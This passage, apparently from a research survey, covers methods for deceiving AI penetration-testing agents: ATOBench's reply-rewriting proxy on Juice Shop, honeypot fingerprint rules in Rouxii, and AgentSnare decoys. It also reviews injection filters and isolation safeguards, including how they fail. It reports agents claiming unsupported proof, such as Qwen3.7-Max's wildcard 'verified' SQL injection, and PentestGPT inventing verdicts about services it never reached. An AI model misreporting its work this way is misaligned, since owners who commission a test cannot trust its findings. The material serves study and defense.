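AgentSnare and the isolated copy both surround an attacker with fake material. A defender who only wants to hide a flaw can instead leave the real application running with the flaw in it and change just the few replies that would prove the flaw exists. The false refusal on the Juice Shop login page works this way, and it gives the agent no fake file or server to examine.

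Chen and colleagues published ATOBench in August 2026 to measure how such changes affect a penetration test. Their only target was Juice Shop. According to OWASP, the foundation that maintains it, Juice Shop contains flaws from the entire OWASP Top Ten, a well-known list of web security risks. Because these flaws are known, the researchers can be sure that a flaw was present when an agent failed to report it.

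### How the proxy changes a reply

A proxy forwards each of the agent's requests to the shop unchanged. The shop carries out the request, and only then does the proxy check the reply against a rule. The rule has three parts: a selector that identifies replies carrying proof of one particular flaw, a transform that rewrites them, and a dose that limits how many the proxy may rewrite. In symbols:

*v*ₜ = *f*(*r*ₜ) if *s*(*a*ₜ, *r*ₜ) = 1 and *n*ₜ < *d*

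*v*ₜ = *r*ₜ otherwise

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's request, *r*ₜ is the native response and *v*ₜ is the response the agent sees. The selector *s* equals 1 when the exchange matches the rule, *f* is the transform, *n*ₜ is the number of replies the proxy has already rewritten, and *d* is the dose. An agent that keeps sending matching requests gets native responses from the (*d* + 1)th matching request onwards, which is the second request when the dose is one. If the dose is unlimited, the agent never gets a native response to a matching request.

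Because the selector works on the shop's actual reply, the proxy can alter only the replies to successful attacks. Failed attacks get the genuine reply. The agent therefore sees failure in both cases and can't tell from one reply whether it is genuine.

Chen and colleagues pair each altered run with a native run that has the same model, prompt, tools and budget, and they reset the shop before every run. The prompt doesn't reveal which reply will change or how. The researchers line up the two runs at the first affected reply and compare what the agent does afterwards. Because a model rarely behaves identically twice, two runs can diverge before the proxy alters anything, so the researchers collected 15 pairs for every combination of model and flaw.

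Tests before the main experiment confirmed that each rule changed only the intended replies, stopped when its dose ran out and left the flaw itself in place.

### Three concealed flaws

| Flaw | What the agent sees | Dose | Route to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the login form and product search | A failed login or an empty product list | Every matching reply | Requests that the rule does not match |
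| One customer can read another's basket | The customer's own basket | First two matching reads | A third read, or a read in the other direction |
| The login token contains a password hash | A working token without the hash | First matching token | Another successful login |

In the SQL injection case, the proxy always replaces the response to a successful attack that matches its rule. The login page shows an error saying the email or password is invalid, and the product search returns an empty list in the shop's normal format. The proxy leaves other responses unchanged, and in the preliminary checks, direct probes still reached a genuine successful login through a route that the selectors did not cover.

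The altered reply hides proof that the attack worked. It also withholds the login token or the records an intruder's agent tried to steal, so the agent can't use them. However, altering the reply doesn't prevent harm inside the database, such as the deletion of records.

The basket flaw is a missing permission check, which lets a logged-in customer read any other customer's basket by changing the number in the request. The agent has two ordinary accounts, A and B. When it uses A's account to request B's basket, the proxy's first two replies contain details that match A, as if the shop had shown A's own basket. The third attempt returns B's basket. If the agent uses B's account to request A's basket instead, it gets the shop's native reply from the first attempt.

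The third flaw is in the JSON Web Token (JWT) that the shop issues after a successful login. The browser sends this signed token with later requests, and anyone who holds it can decode it. Juice Shop's token includes the user's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker may be able to crack. The proxy removes the hash from the first matching token and re-signs it. In the preliminary checks, the shop accepted the altered token for four protected requests, so an agent that tests the token will find that it works. The next successful login produces a token that includes the hash.

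### Grounded verification

Chen and colleagues express the three requirements for grounded verification as a formula:

*G* = 1 if *E* = 1, *C* = 1 and *S* = 1, and *G* = 0 otherwise

*E* records whether the agent obtained real evidence of the flaw, such as the contents of another customer's basket. *C* records whether the final report presents the flaw as verified. *S* records whether the trajectory supports that claim, not counting the report's own wording. The grounded verification rate is the percentage of runs in which *G* = 1. A human expert checked the labels for all 450 reports without knowing which runs the proxy had altered.

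The measure counts only proof of the specific flaw being tested. In the basket case, an agent scores zero if it proves a different permission flaw but misses the basket flaw, or if it mentions the basket flaw only as a suspicion. An agent with a low rate may therefore still have found flaws worth repairing.

### Results for five models

The experiment covered 450 runs, half with native replies and half with altered ones. Each cell below gives the number of grounded runs out of 15 for each condition, native first.

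| Model | Basket | Login token | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 → 8 | 15 → 13 | 9 → 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 → 4 | 9 → 10 | 7 → 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 → 4 | 11 → 3 | 9 → 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 9 → 8 | 13 → 10 | 4 → 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10 → 6 | 15 → 8 | 4 → 0 |
| All models | 45.3% → 40.0% | 84.0% → 58.7% | 44.0% → 0% |

SQL injection is the only case in which all five models got worse, and each fell to zero. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 33.3 to 54.7 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

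The basket result is much weaker evidence of an effect. The agents failed in 45 of the 75 altered runs, only four more than in the native runs, so most of those failures may have had nothing to do with deception. GLM-5.2 did slightly better when the proxy altered the replies.

The token result is more surprising because the proxy changed only one token, once, and the next login would have corrected the error. Even so, the number of grounded runs fell from 63 to 44. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max account for 15 of the 19 lost runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the same perfect native score as Qwen3.7-Max, lost only two. Skill on an honest target therefore did not reliably predict how well a model coped with the altered token.

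### Where the agents lost the evidence

To find where verification failed, Chen and colleagues traced each altered run from the agent's change of approach to its evidence and final report. For each flaw, they defined in advance what counted as a useful change of approach. For SQL injection, this meant a different kind of input, a different vulnerable page or an independent cross-check. Repeating a request to the same page did not count.

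In the basket case, the agent made a useful change in 39 of the 75 altered runs. It then obtained real evidence in 25 of those 39, and 22 ended with a supported report. Another eight runs reached a grounded finding by a path that didn't fit the researchers' definition of a useful change, for a total of 30.

In this case, more runs failed without a useful change of approach than after one. Of the 36 agents that made no such change, 28 ended without a grounded finding, compared with 17 of the 39 that did. Some of those 28 may never have investigated baskets closely, as probably happened in many native runs too. Chen and colleagues instead identify recovery after a change of approach as the main obstacle, because only 25 of the 39 attempts produced evidence.

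In the token case, the agent obtained a token with the hash in 45 altered runs and produced a supported report in 44 of them. In six of those 44, its reasons for stopping were internally inconsistent, but the report was still sound. The researchers attribute only one of the 31 failures to the step between evidence and report. In the other 30, the agent had no positive evidence to report, so the larger problem was getting a second token or recognising what it contained.

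The SQL injection runs failed earlier and more completely. None of the 75 agents recovered any proof, and only 19 made a useful change of approach. Since changing approach never worked, a more flexible agent would have gained nothing unless it also happened to find a request outside the rule.

### Three pairs of runs

Chen and colleagues describe one pair of runs for each flaw, all with Qwen3.7-Max. The pairs show how a recoverable error differs from one that reaches the report.

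In the native SQL injection run, the agent obtained a login token with administrator rights on its ninth request. It later repeated the attack twice. It also used the product search to extract users' email addresses and password hashes, which confirmed the flaw in a second way. The run ended after 63 requests with a supported finding.

In the altered run, the agent started with the product search, and its eighth request returned an empty list. Over the next dozen requests it tried several kinds of injection, and each one that succeeded also returned an empty list. The agent treated this as a syntax problem and looked for another way to write the attack. It returned to the search later and then tried the login form twice, but both login attempts appeared to fail.

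After 85 requests, the agent reported a SQL injection flaw as verified. Its evidence was the response to a search for a percent sign. This character commonly stands for any text in database searches, so searching for it can return every product. That result shows only that the search accepts wildcards, as many harmless searches do, and not that a visitor can change the database query.

The claim was true because the product search was vulnerable, and an owner who acted on it might repair the right page. Grounded verification still counts the run as a failure, because the same reasoning would produce the same finding on a site with no injection flaw.

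The basket pair went better. With native replies, the agent logged in as user 24, who owned basket 6, and read basket 7, which belonged to user 25. It confirmed the flaw by reading basket 6 from user 25's account.

In the altered run, the agent requested basket 7 and received basket 6 again. It first called the result critical, apparently because the request had succeeded. Then it read the reply more carefully, noticed that the data was its own and considered that this "might actually be a protection mechanism". It next requested basket 1, which belonged to user 1, and the shop returned it. The rule evidently did not cover this request, so the agent had its proof one step after the false reply, and its final report contained a supported finding.

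The agent could recover because it had asked for basket 7 and could see the number 6 in the false reply. An empty search result contains no such mismatch with the request, since a search that finds no products should look exactly the same.

In the token pair, the agent recovered without having to notice the alteration. The altered run began with a new user's login, which produced a token without the password hash. The agent decoded the token, listed its contents and used it to open an account page, but made no claim about a password hash. Twelve requests later, it logged in as an administrator and received a token that contained the hash. Two further logins confirmed the finding, and the report cited only the later tokens.

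The token case may measure how thoroughly an agent explores the shop more than how sceptical it is, because a second login is a normal part of testing a web application. An agent could believe every reply and still pass if it logged in again and looked at the new token.

### More requests and more time

Like most of the models, Qwen3.7-Max worked harder when its SQL injection attempts seemed to fail. The table gives the median change from a native run to its paired altered run, counted from the first affected reply. The ranges cover the middle half of the 75 pairs.

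| Activity in the SQL injection runs | Median change | Middle half of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | +14 | +3.5 to +31 |
| Repeated actions | +9 | +3 to +20 |
| Switches between parts of the site | +5 | +1 to +14 |
| Switches between kinds of input | +6 | +3 to +11 |

The altered run was longer in 64 of the 75 pairs, so a few very long runs do not explain the increase. In the basket and token cases, the median run gained only one or two actions.

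Part of the difference is expected, because an agent that has proved a flaw can move on, while one whose proof has disappeared has a reason to keep looking. The extra work failed because most of it went through the same altered channel. As the earlier probability example showed, an agent can't use repeated failures to tell a safe page from one that always conceals success. The agents switched between pages and kinds of input, but the rule applied to successful attacks on both vulnerable pages, whatever syntax the agents used in the recorded attempts.

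A defender trying to slow an intruder would welcome those 14 actions. Causing them takes almost no resources, since the proxy only rewrites a reply and needs neither a language model nor a decoy server. But the same activity could mislead an owner who commissioned the test, because a long log of varied injection attempts looks like thorough work and might make a negative result more convincing than it should be.

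Chen and colleagues also checked whether the agents had run out of time. They ran 18 more SQL injection pairs with Kimi-K2.6 and doubled the time limit from 2,400 to 4,800 seconds. With native replies, the agent claimed in 16 of the 18 reports to have verified one of the two SQL injection flaws. With altered replies, it made no such claim in 14 reports, and the other four were too ambiguous to classify.

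Extra time by itself therefore didn't help this model. The check doesn't show whether more tool calls would help, though the researchers acknowledge that a larger call budget could change the model's behaviour. An agent with hundreds of calls might happen to send a request that the rule doesn't cover, or it might use them all on more variations of the attack that the proxy conceals.

### When a negative report is reasonable

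An agent could have followed its instructions perfectly and still scored 0%, so the fall to 0% across all five models does not necessarily show poor judgement. Under the prompt, a finding counted as verified only once concrete behaviour had proved it, and the proxy removed that proof from every matching reply. To score, an agent had to report the flaw as verified, which it could not honestly do if it saw only the altered replies.

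The prompt also restricted testing to the shop's own address, so the agent had no other source to consult. Zhan and colleagues use the same restriction in their model, in which a deceived agent can look for inconsistencies or express uncertainty but cannot query another source. Their error rate excludes agents that decline to give a verdict, but under grounded verification such an agent scores the same as one that was completely fooled.

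Sheng and colleagues blame an agent only when it had a way to discover the truth, and every EnvTrustBench case provides one. ATOBench formally meets the same condition because some traffic always stays native, but a competent tester may still be unlikely to discover the truth. In the basket and token cases, the agent could discover it by trying a third time or logging in again. In the SQL injection case, all 19 agents that made a useful change of approach missed the truth.

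This difference also limits comparisons between the three flaws. The SQL injection rule could act on any number of replies, while the others stopped after one or two. The experiment therefore can't show whether proof of SQL injection is unusually easy to hide or whether any flaw would disappear from the reports if the proxy hid it every time. Researchers could test this by limiting the SQL injection rule to two replies or by removing the limit on the basket rule.

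The models' familiarity with the target may also have affected the results. Juice Shop is widely used in training courses and hacking competitions, so the models may have learned about its flaws before the test. A model that recognised the shop would have good reason to distrust an empty search result and keep trying. On an unfamiliar application, agents might give up after much less work and produce a negative report.

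An accurate report would say only that the tests did not demonstrate SQL injection, not that the login page is safe. The 0% figure includes reports that make either statement, as well as reports that list the flaw as suspected. The prompt did little to distinguish the two statements, because it defined a rejected finding as one the agent had tested and not supported. An agent that followed the prompt could therefore list a real, exploitable flaw as rejected.

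Companies that handle payment cards already have a stricter convention for automated scans. According to Detectify's *Scan Results & Compliance*, a scan cannot pass if it detects a firewall or similar system interfering with it, and Coalfire's *Scan Interference* (2019) counts modified traffic as interference. Applying this convention to agents would make many negative findings inconclusive. But it would help only if someone noticed the interference, and ATOBench's altered replies look like ordinary ones.

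### Claims of proof without evidence

Qwen3.7-Max's wildcard finding can't be excused in the same way. The agent didn't have to claim it had verified anything, and the prompt included a separate category for suspected flaws. In the longer runs with Kimi-K2.6, none of the 18 altered reports claimed clear proof of SQL injection, so concealment doesn't force an agent to make a false claim.

The error also happened despite unusually direct warnings. The prompt told the agents that the benchmark measured their behaviour "under clean and deceptive runtime conditions". It instructed them not to trust the target's responses, to separate observed facts from the target's claims, not to stop just because the target appeared secure, and to record any point at which the target's content changed their plans. Every run used the same prompt, so the experiment can't show how much worse the agents would have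 done without the warnings.

These warnings deal mainly with whether the target's replies are genuine. The reply to the percent sign may well have been genuine, but the agent misjudged what it proved after the proxy had removed the better evidence. A prompt that makes an agent more suspicious of the target won't necessarily make it more careful about its inferences.

A defender can also cause unsupported claims directly by supplying false proof, as Roh and colleagues did with the secrets they planted for ARTEX. Their harness detected a planted value in 55 of 110 valid runs. In 18 of these, the value appeared only in raw tool output and ARTEX never recorded it. ARTEX questioned the value in another seven, and the remaining 30 are the false reports mentioned earlier. The researchers coded the runs only once, with help from a language model, so the exact split is uncertain.

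When ARTEX did become suspicious, it was because of consistency checks. In one run, it concluded that a debugging page could not be trusted because the page always returned the same secret and reported success even when asked to connect to a closed port. In another, it sent control requests and found that a page returned a fixed set of credentials whenever the request resembled a common attack. ARTEX described this as a possible decoy but still listed the credentials as a sensitive exposure. Across all runs, it called something a decoy or trap in ten reports, but five of those reports presented another planted value as genuine.

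A control request can expose false proof, because a fake success often appears where no success should be possible, but it is much less useful against hidden proof. If an agent sends Juice Shop a harmless search for a product that doesn't exist, the shop correctly returns an empty list. The proxy returns the same empty list after a successful injection, so comparing the two responses gives the agent no reason to suspect that the attack worked.

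## Agents that look for signs of deception

Roh and colleagues asked ARTEX to be sceptical, and it identified some planted values as decoys but reported others as genuine. An operator can go further and give the agent specific signs of deception to look for and a policy for responding to them. The agent may then avoid wasting calls on honeypots, but it may also mistake a real system for a fake and miss a flaw. Researchers first saw both effects in people.

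### What a warning does to human attackers

Decoys can affect attackers who encounter them, and so can merely believing that decoys may be present. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects. They recruited professional red-teamers, who attack systems with permission to test them. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results for 123 of the 139 participants.

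Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a network with 50 real machines. Two of the four groups also faced 50 decoys, which responded to scans much like real machines but never let an attack succeed. The researchers told one group with decoys and one without that there might be deception on the network. The table shows two measures of progress. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had left several real machines open to it.

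| Group | Detected EternalBlue attempts on real machines (mean) | Successful exploits reported (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys, warning | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys and a warning together had the strongest effect. Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned first touched one sooner, after 12 minutes on average compared with 21 minutes for the unwarned group, and chose twice as many decoys as targets. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were looking for the deception. One warned participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". Warned participants also took longer to select their first real machine (175 minutes instead of 129), but this difference was not statistically significant.

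People who faced decoys without a warning lost time in another way. Their screens showed nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group's, probably because they kept retrying attacks that could not work and blamed themselves or their tools.

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire to test whether people can tell traps from real weaknesses. The 47 participants, mostly security professionals, looked at extracts such as file listings and web server replies, and marked anything they would attack and anything they would avoid because they thought it was a trap. They chose to attack the traps in 37% of answers and recognised them in 15%. They saw traps in 9% of their answers about harmless extracts.

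For five kinds of trap, the researchers showed people the same real weakness with and without a trap beside it. The trap made them 22% less likely, on average, to mark the weakness as something to attack. Only two of the five traps, both fake web headers, had a significant effect individually. The participants weren't attacking a live system and typically spent 19 seconds on an extract, so a real attacker might go back and find the weakness later.

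### One agent with two prompts

The Rouxii agent, built by researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, receives much more specific help than the vague warning in the Tularosa study. For each service on the target, the model chooses which probes to run, fixed programs carry them out, and the model then labels the service as a honeypot, real or absent.

*Rouxii* compares two versions of this agent that differ only in the prompt. In the basic version, the model sees the raw results of the probes. In the deception-aware version, the prompt also points out "fingerprints", which are known quirks of particular honeypots, and gives rules for interpreting them. One rule identifies an SSH server as a honeypot if it accepts a nonexistent username. Another identifies a web page as a honeypot if it has a header that always gives the same date in 1993.

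The targets were three open-source honeypots: Cowrie; Conpot, which imitates an industrial controller with a web page; and GasPot, which imitates the gauge on a fuel tank. The researchers arranged them in eleven network set-ups, some of which included a real SSH server. They ran both versions on three open models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, each with roughly 30 billion parameters) and repeated everything twelve times. Including those from two other agents used for comparison, they collected 1,544 reports. The table shows how many honeypots the three models identified correctly in total.

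| Imitated service | Basic prompt | Deception-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SSH login (Cowrie) | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Web page (Conpot) | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| Controller, Modbus protocol (Conpot) | 0 of 216 | 194 of 216 (90%) |
| Controller, S7 protocol (Conpot) | 4 of 216 (2%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| Fuel-tank gauge (GasPot) | 5 of 216 (2%) | 214 of 216 (99%) |
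| All | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |

The deception-aware version was wrong in one of its 142 verdicts on the real SSH server (0.7%), compared with seven of 142 (4.9%) for the basic version, so its higher detection rate did not come from calling everything a honeypot. In every repetition, it identified at least 94.0% of the honeypots, while the basic version identified at most 23.8%.

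### Framing or knowledge?

Both versions ran the same probes, and the fingerprints appeared in the results about equally often. On the Conpot and GasPot services, they appeared in 853 of 857 cases with the basic prompt and in all 861 with the other. The basic agent had therefore nearly always received the evidence but had not interpreted it as a sign of a honeypot, which *Rouxii* attributes to a lack of framing.

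The prompt supplied more than "framing". It linked each quirk to a verdict, so the 97% figure partly measures how well the models followed rules. The results for individual services also suggest a lack of knowledge. Without help, the models did fairly well on SSH, which is common in their training data, but hardly ever recognised a fake controller or fuel gauge. The paper describes this as a knowledge gap at one point. A third prompt that warned of honeypots but listed no fingerprints would have helped to separate the effect of framing from that of knowledge.

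The deception-aware version of the agent flagged some targets as honeypots but still called 58% of them vulnerable, so a report based on its answers could list fake systems among those that need repair. The researchers also showed that an agent could attack some of the honeypots it detected, and they reported the flaws to the maintainers.

### Why PentestGPT stalled

PentestGPT, which received no fingerprints, identified 106 of the 1,008 honeypots (11%). It gave a verdict based on contact with the service for only 382 honeypots. It stalled on 511, and for the other 115 it made up a verdict about a service it had never reached.

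Most of the stalls involved industrial services, which reply only to messages in the right format. PentestGPT relied on general networking tools that opened a connection and waited for a reply that never came. With DeepSeek-R1, its runs took almost two and a half hours on average, compared with about five minutes for the basic version of Rouxii.

A real controller would probably have ignored the same messages. The stalls are therefore better evidence of PentestGPT's inexperience with industrial equipment than of the decoys' quality. PentestGPT could also invent such verdicts on a non-deceptive target, whose owner could not easily tell them from real results.

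### How far the 97% figure applies

The researchers gave the agent fingerprints for the same three honeypots used in the test. A defender can remove a quirk once it becomes known, and the agent would have no fingerprint for a decoy built for one company. However, many owners do not keep their honeypots up to date. *Rouxii* cites an earlier internet-wide survey that found 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had not been updated in the previous 31 months.

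The false alarm rate is even less certain because it comes from one kind of real service. The test included no real industrial equipment, although the prompt made the most difference there. Under one rule, a controller that identifies itself as a Siemens Simatic is a honeypot. Siemens sells real controllers under that name, so the agent could dismiss a genuine one.

### Choosing which hosts to attack

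An agent can act on its suspicion that a host is fake without making a final decision about it. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, suspicion is one of several factors that determine where the agent spends its budget. The test network had 8 honeypots and 12 deliberately vulnerable real machines. The attacker was CAI running on OpenAI's o3-mini, with $1 to $5 to spend on model fees.

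Before the agent tries to break in, a program sends the host two sets of unusual messages and compares the replies with those of known honeypots and real systems. It rejects the host only if both sets of replies look more like a honeypot's. This check rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines. A simpler check that used only banners rejected three honeypots and one real machine.

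The agent then ranks the remaining hosts by a score:

*s* = *bV* − (1 − *b*)*P* − *μc*

*b* measures how genuine the host looks, from 0 to 1, and *V* is the severity of its known vulnerability on the same scale. The researchers set *P*, the penalty for entering a honeypot, at 0.438. The last term lowers the score as the agent spends money on the host, where *c* is the amount spent so far in dollars and *μ* is its weight. The agent attacks the host with the highest positive score.

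Suppose that host A has *b* = 0.70 and *V* = 0.75, while host B looks more suspicious (*b* = 0.55) but has a more severe flaw (*V* = 0.98). Before the agent spends anything, A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.34, so it starts with A. The weight *μ* starts at 10, so if the agent spends two cents on A without getting in, A's score falls to 0.19 and the agent switches to B.

The weight is supposed to rise when the agent spends too fast and fall when it spends slowly. But if costs are in dollars, the published settings let the weight change by only about 0.5 over a $5 budget, so the penalty stays almost constant.

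Once the agent has broken in, a second check runs harmless commands to see whether the machine behaves like a real operating system. It then tries to send messages from the machine to a collector that the attacker controls. This check correctly classified all eight honeypots and all eight real machines in the test. It also cut the average cost of entering a honeypot from 50 cents to about four cents.

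That perfect result depends on the researchers' network setup, which blocked outgoing traffic from the honeypots but allowed it from the real machines. A well-protected company server may also block such traffic, and the agent would then abandon a real target. Some honeypots also let traffic out. *Rouxii* notes, for example, that older versions of Cowrie made real outgoing web requests.

The researchers compared the full policy with two simpler ones and then removed its parts one at a time. The table shows averages over three runs with a $5 budget. The agent could break into only four of the 12 real machines, so four was the highest possible score.

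| Policy | Real hosts confirmed | Spent on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 3.66 | $0.18 |
| Equal budget for each host | 3.00 | $0.23 |
| Random choice of host | 2.33 | $0.20 |
| Full policy without the check before entry | 3.33 | $0.61 |
| Full policy without the check after entry | 2.66 | $0.31 |
| Full policy without the cost penalty | 0.33 | $0.00 |

Over three runs, the full policy confirmed 11 hosts, compared with nine and seven for the simpler policies. With a $1 budget, each policy confirmed one host in three runs.

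The simpler policies spent less than 5% of their budgets on honeypots, so avoiding honeypots can explain little of the difference at $5. The cost penalty mattered far more. Without it, the agent had no reason to lower a host's priority as its spending there grew, and used up its budget before reaching any honeypots. An attacker might therefore gain more from learning when to give up on a difficult host than from learning to recognise honeypots.

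### A deception-aware agent against AgentSnare

Rouxii's rules describe honeypots that have been public for years. Wang and colleagues tested Rouxii against AgentSnare, which builds a consistent decoy around each agent's probes. They ran the agent on GPT-5.4, the same model they had used with PentestGPT in the main experiment.

| Attacker | Delay | Divert | Success claims based on decoy evidence | Applications exploited |
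|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, no warning | 37.7% | 45.0% | 166 of 172 (96.5%) | 0 of 15 |
| Rouxii | 39.6% | 50.2% | 236 of 304 (77.6%) | 0 of 15 |

Rouxii made a slightly larger share of its calls in the decoy than the agent that received no warning, and it exploited nothing. The only apparent improvement was that it based a smaller share of its claims on decoy evidence. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that checking for deception made Rouxii more cautious about submitting proof.

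The percentage fell because Rouxii made 68 claims without decoy evidence, compared with PentestGPT's six. Rouxii also made more claims that rested on decoy evidence, and more claims overall (304 compared with 172). Since no attack on a real application succeeded, the 68 claims were wrong too. The two agents also have different harnesses, so the difference in their results may have nothing to do with looking for deception.

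GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded even without a defence, so AgentSnare had few attacks to stop. Rouxii achieved one exploit against HoneyLLMd, which lacks AgentSnare's record of established facts. Repeating the test with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest attacker in the main experiment, would be more informative.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often Rouxii labelled the decoy a honeypot, so it may have missed the deception, or suspected it and carried on anyway. Either way, its success against Cowrie and Conpot did not carry over to a decoy with no published fingerprints. That could change if many companies installed AgentSnare and attackers had time to study it.

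### The cost of false suspicion

Every rule that helps an agent avoid decoys can also make it avoid something real. For example, the prompts that stopped nearly all of CHeaT's tricks also made PentestGPT reject most harmless items.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem if honeypots are rare. Suppose an agent identifies 97% of honeypots and wrongly flags 0.7% of real services, as Rouxii did. If it examines 1,000 services and 200 are honeypots, it flags 194 honeypots and about six real services, so about 3% of its warnings are wrong. If only ten are honeypots, it flags about ten honeypots and seven real services, and about 42% of its warnings are wrong.

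The first case is plausible on the public internet. According to a census cited in *Rouxii*, about one in five apparent industrial devices there is a honeypot or otherwise anomalous. An agent inside a company network may not know the proportion on that network.

The right level of suspicion also depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a host is a honeypot, *L* the loss from attacking a honeypot and *G* the loss from skipping a real host. Skipping the host is better on average only if:

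*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose skipping a real host costs the attacker the equivalent of 50 cents. If entering a honeypot also costs 50 cents, the agent should skip any host that is more likely than not to be fake. If a check after entry lets the agent leave quickly and reduces the cost of that mistake to four cents, early rejection matters much less, and the agent should skip a host only when it is more than 92% sure the host is fake.

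An intruder who skips a real host can often find another, but a tester who skips one may leave the owner with an exploitable flaw for months. If skipping a real host is 20 times as bad as wasting time on a decoy, the threshold for skipping rises to a 95% probability that the host is a decoy. The same prompt could therefore be sensible for an intruder but harmful for a legitimate tester.

The Tularosa study offers some evidence of this drawback in people. Of the two groups that faced no decoys, the warned group reported an average of 4.8 successful exploits and the unwarned group 8.4. However, both groups made almost the same number of EternalBlue attempts on real machines, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues do not report a significant difference on either measure.

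A warning also changed what Rouxii planned to do. The researchers asked each version for its next step, then asked again after telling it that some of the services were honeypots. The deception-aware version switched to avoiding the target in 40% of the cases where it had first chosen to attack (234 of 584), compared with 23% for the basic version (183 of 795). These targets included both honeypots and real services, which the paper does not separate, so Rouxii may have wrongly avoided some real services.

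A defender can deliberately cause such mistakes. Tracebit's fake report did this by labelling real targets as canaries. A defender could also give a real web server the 1993 date that Rouxii's rules associate with Conpot, which would take one line of configuration and no decoy. An intruder who controls a company's server could do the same to keep the company's own testing agent away from it.

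## How an agent can check what a target tells it

An agent that suspects a false refusal on the Juice Shop login page still has to find out whether the flaw exists. Developers have built several kinds of safeguard that could help, and some also protect the agent's operator. Each is effective against only some deceptive responses.

| Safeguard | What it helps against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
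| Warnings and structured records | Claims the target makes about itself | The agent accurately records a false reply |
| Filters for injected instructions | Hidden commands | New wording gets through, and a false fact contains no command |
| Isolation from keys and the operator's machine | Theft of secrets, counterattacks | The agent still believes false replies |
| Differential tests | Careless fakes, lies that cover only some requests | The lie covers the comparison too |
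| Confirmation from outside the target | Fake proof | The defender forges or hides the confirmation |
| A separate validator | Findings the agent misjudged or made up | The validator receives the same false replies |

### Warnings and records

The ATOBench prompt warned agents not to trust the target and told them to keep a "belief ledger". Agents had to record each important belief with its source, a confidence level and a status (unverified, verified, contradicted or rejected). If a new observation contradicted a verified belief, the agent had to downgrade the belief and run one focused check before changing its strategy.

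A ledger should help with a false version number in a banner or a statement on a page that the page is secure, because the agent can record these as unverified claims. It is less useful against the false refusal, which the agent would correctly record as an observation. Chen and colleagues also didn't require the agent to write the ledger down, so the agent could lose it along with other details in a long run.

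The harness can keep a more reliable record than the model. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a small script that runs after every tool call and saves the command, its output and a hash of the output, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The agent then can't successfully cite a reply it never received unless it tampers with the record. That might be possible, because the script stores the hash beside the output and an agent that can write to that folder could replace both. Even an intact record proves only that the target sent a reply, so a false refusal would also have a genuine record.

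Better records can also stop an agent from turning weak evidence into a firm conclusion. The system in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) splits each claim into smaller ones and labels each as supported, true but harmless, lacking enough evidence, or invalid. It would split Qwen3.7-Max's mistaken proof of SQL injection into the claim that the search accepts wildcards, which is true but harmless, and the claim that a visitor can change the database query, which lacks enough evidence. After a series of false refusals, an agent could report that it had too little evidence to judge the login form, instead of ruling out the flaw.

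### Filters for injected instructions

The guardrails that Alias Robotics added to CAI cut successful prompt injections from 128 of 140 attempts to none. They have four layers:

1. The agent can run its commands in a container, a disposable sandbox that resets after each session.
2. A filter checks web replies for known injection patterns before the model reads them. If it finds one, the agent gets an error instead of the reply.
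3. Another filter stops the agent from saving scripts that decode and run hidden commands.
4. Further checks use patterns and an AI model to examine the agent's input, and block outgoing web requests that would include the results of local commands.

The protection added an average delay of only 12.3 milliseconds. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report only the combined result, so it is unclear which layers were responsible for it. The second layer still labels outside content as data, although they had blamed a similar label for making the original attack more convincing.

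The 140 attempts covered only 14 variants, so they are weaker evidence about new attacks than 140 different variants would be. The variants were not a random sample of all possible injections, but even if they had been, zero successes out of 14 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 19% of variants getting through. The researchers describe the protection as fragile and expect new model capabilities to create ways around it.

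The paper also claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but its results section doesn't describe any test on harmless pages. False positives are especially a problem in penetration testing, where attack code and encoded commands are ordinary evidence. An intruder could also add a known injection pattern to a page so that the filter withholds the whole page from the owner's tester.

Other defences against injection have similar limits. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that training models to prioritise trusted instructions reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. It concludes that the defences it covers offer only partial protection.

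### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do after it obeys a malicious instruction. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a design that gives different agents access to different tools and makes them communicate in a fixed data format. All 649 injections in the test had worked against a single agent running GPT-5-mini. The fixed format alone reduced the success rate to 14.18%, or about 92 attacks. Separating the tools alone reduced it to 0.31%, or about two attacks, and no attack succeeded with both measures in place.

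A penetration-testing agent is harder to divide in this way than these general-purpose agents because it has to read a hostile server's reply closely and then use a command shell to build the next attack. Developers can instead limit what the shell can reach, as Strix's developers did by keeping its API key outside the sandbox.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system that creates a new container for each job, gives it only the credentials that job needs, and deletes it afterwards. However, all the agents on a job share one container, including the agent that checks the findings. An attacker who took over the container through an injected command could tamper with the tools and files used for that check. Giving the checking agent its own container would reduce this risk.

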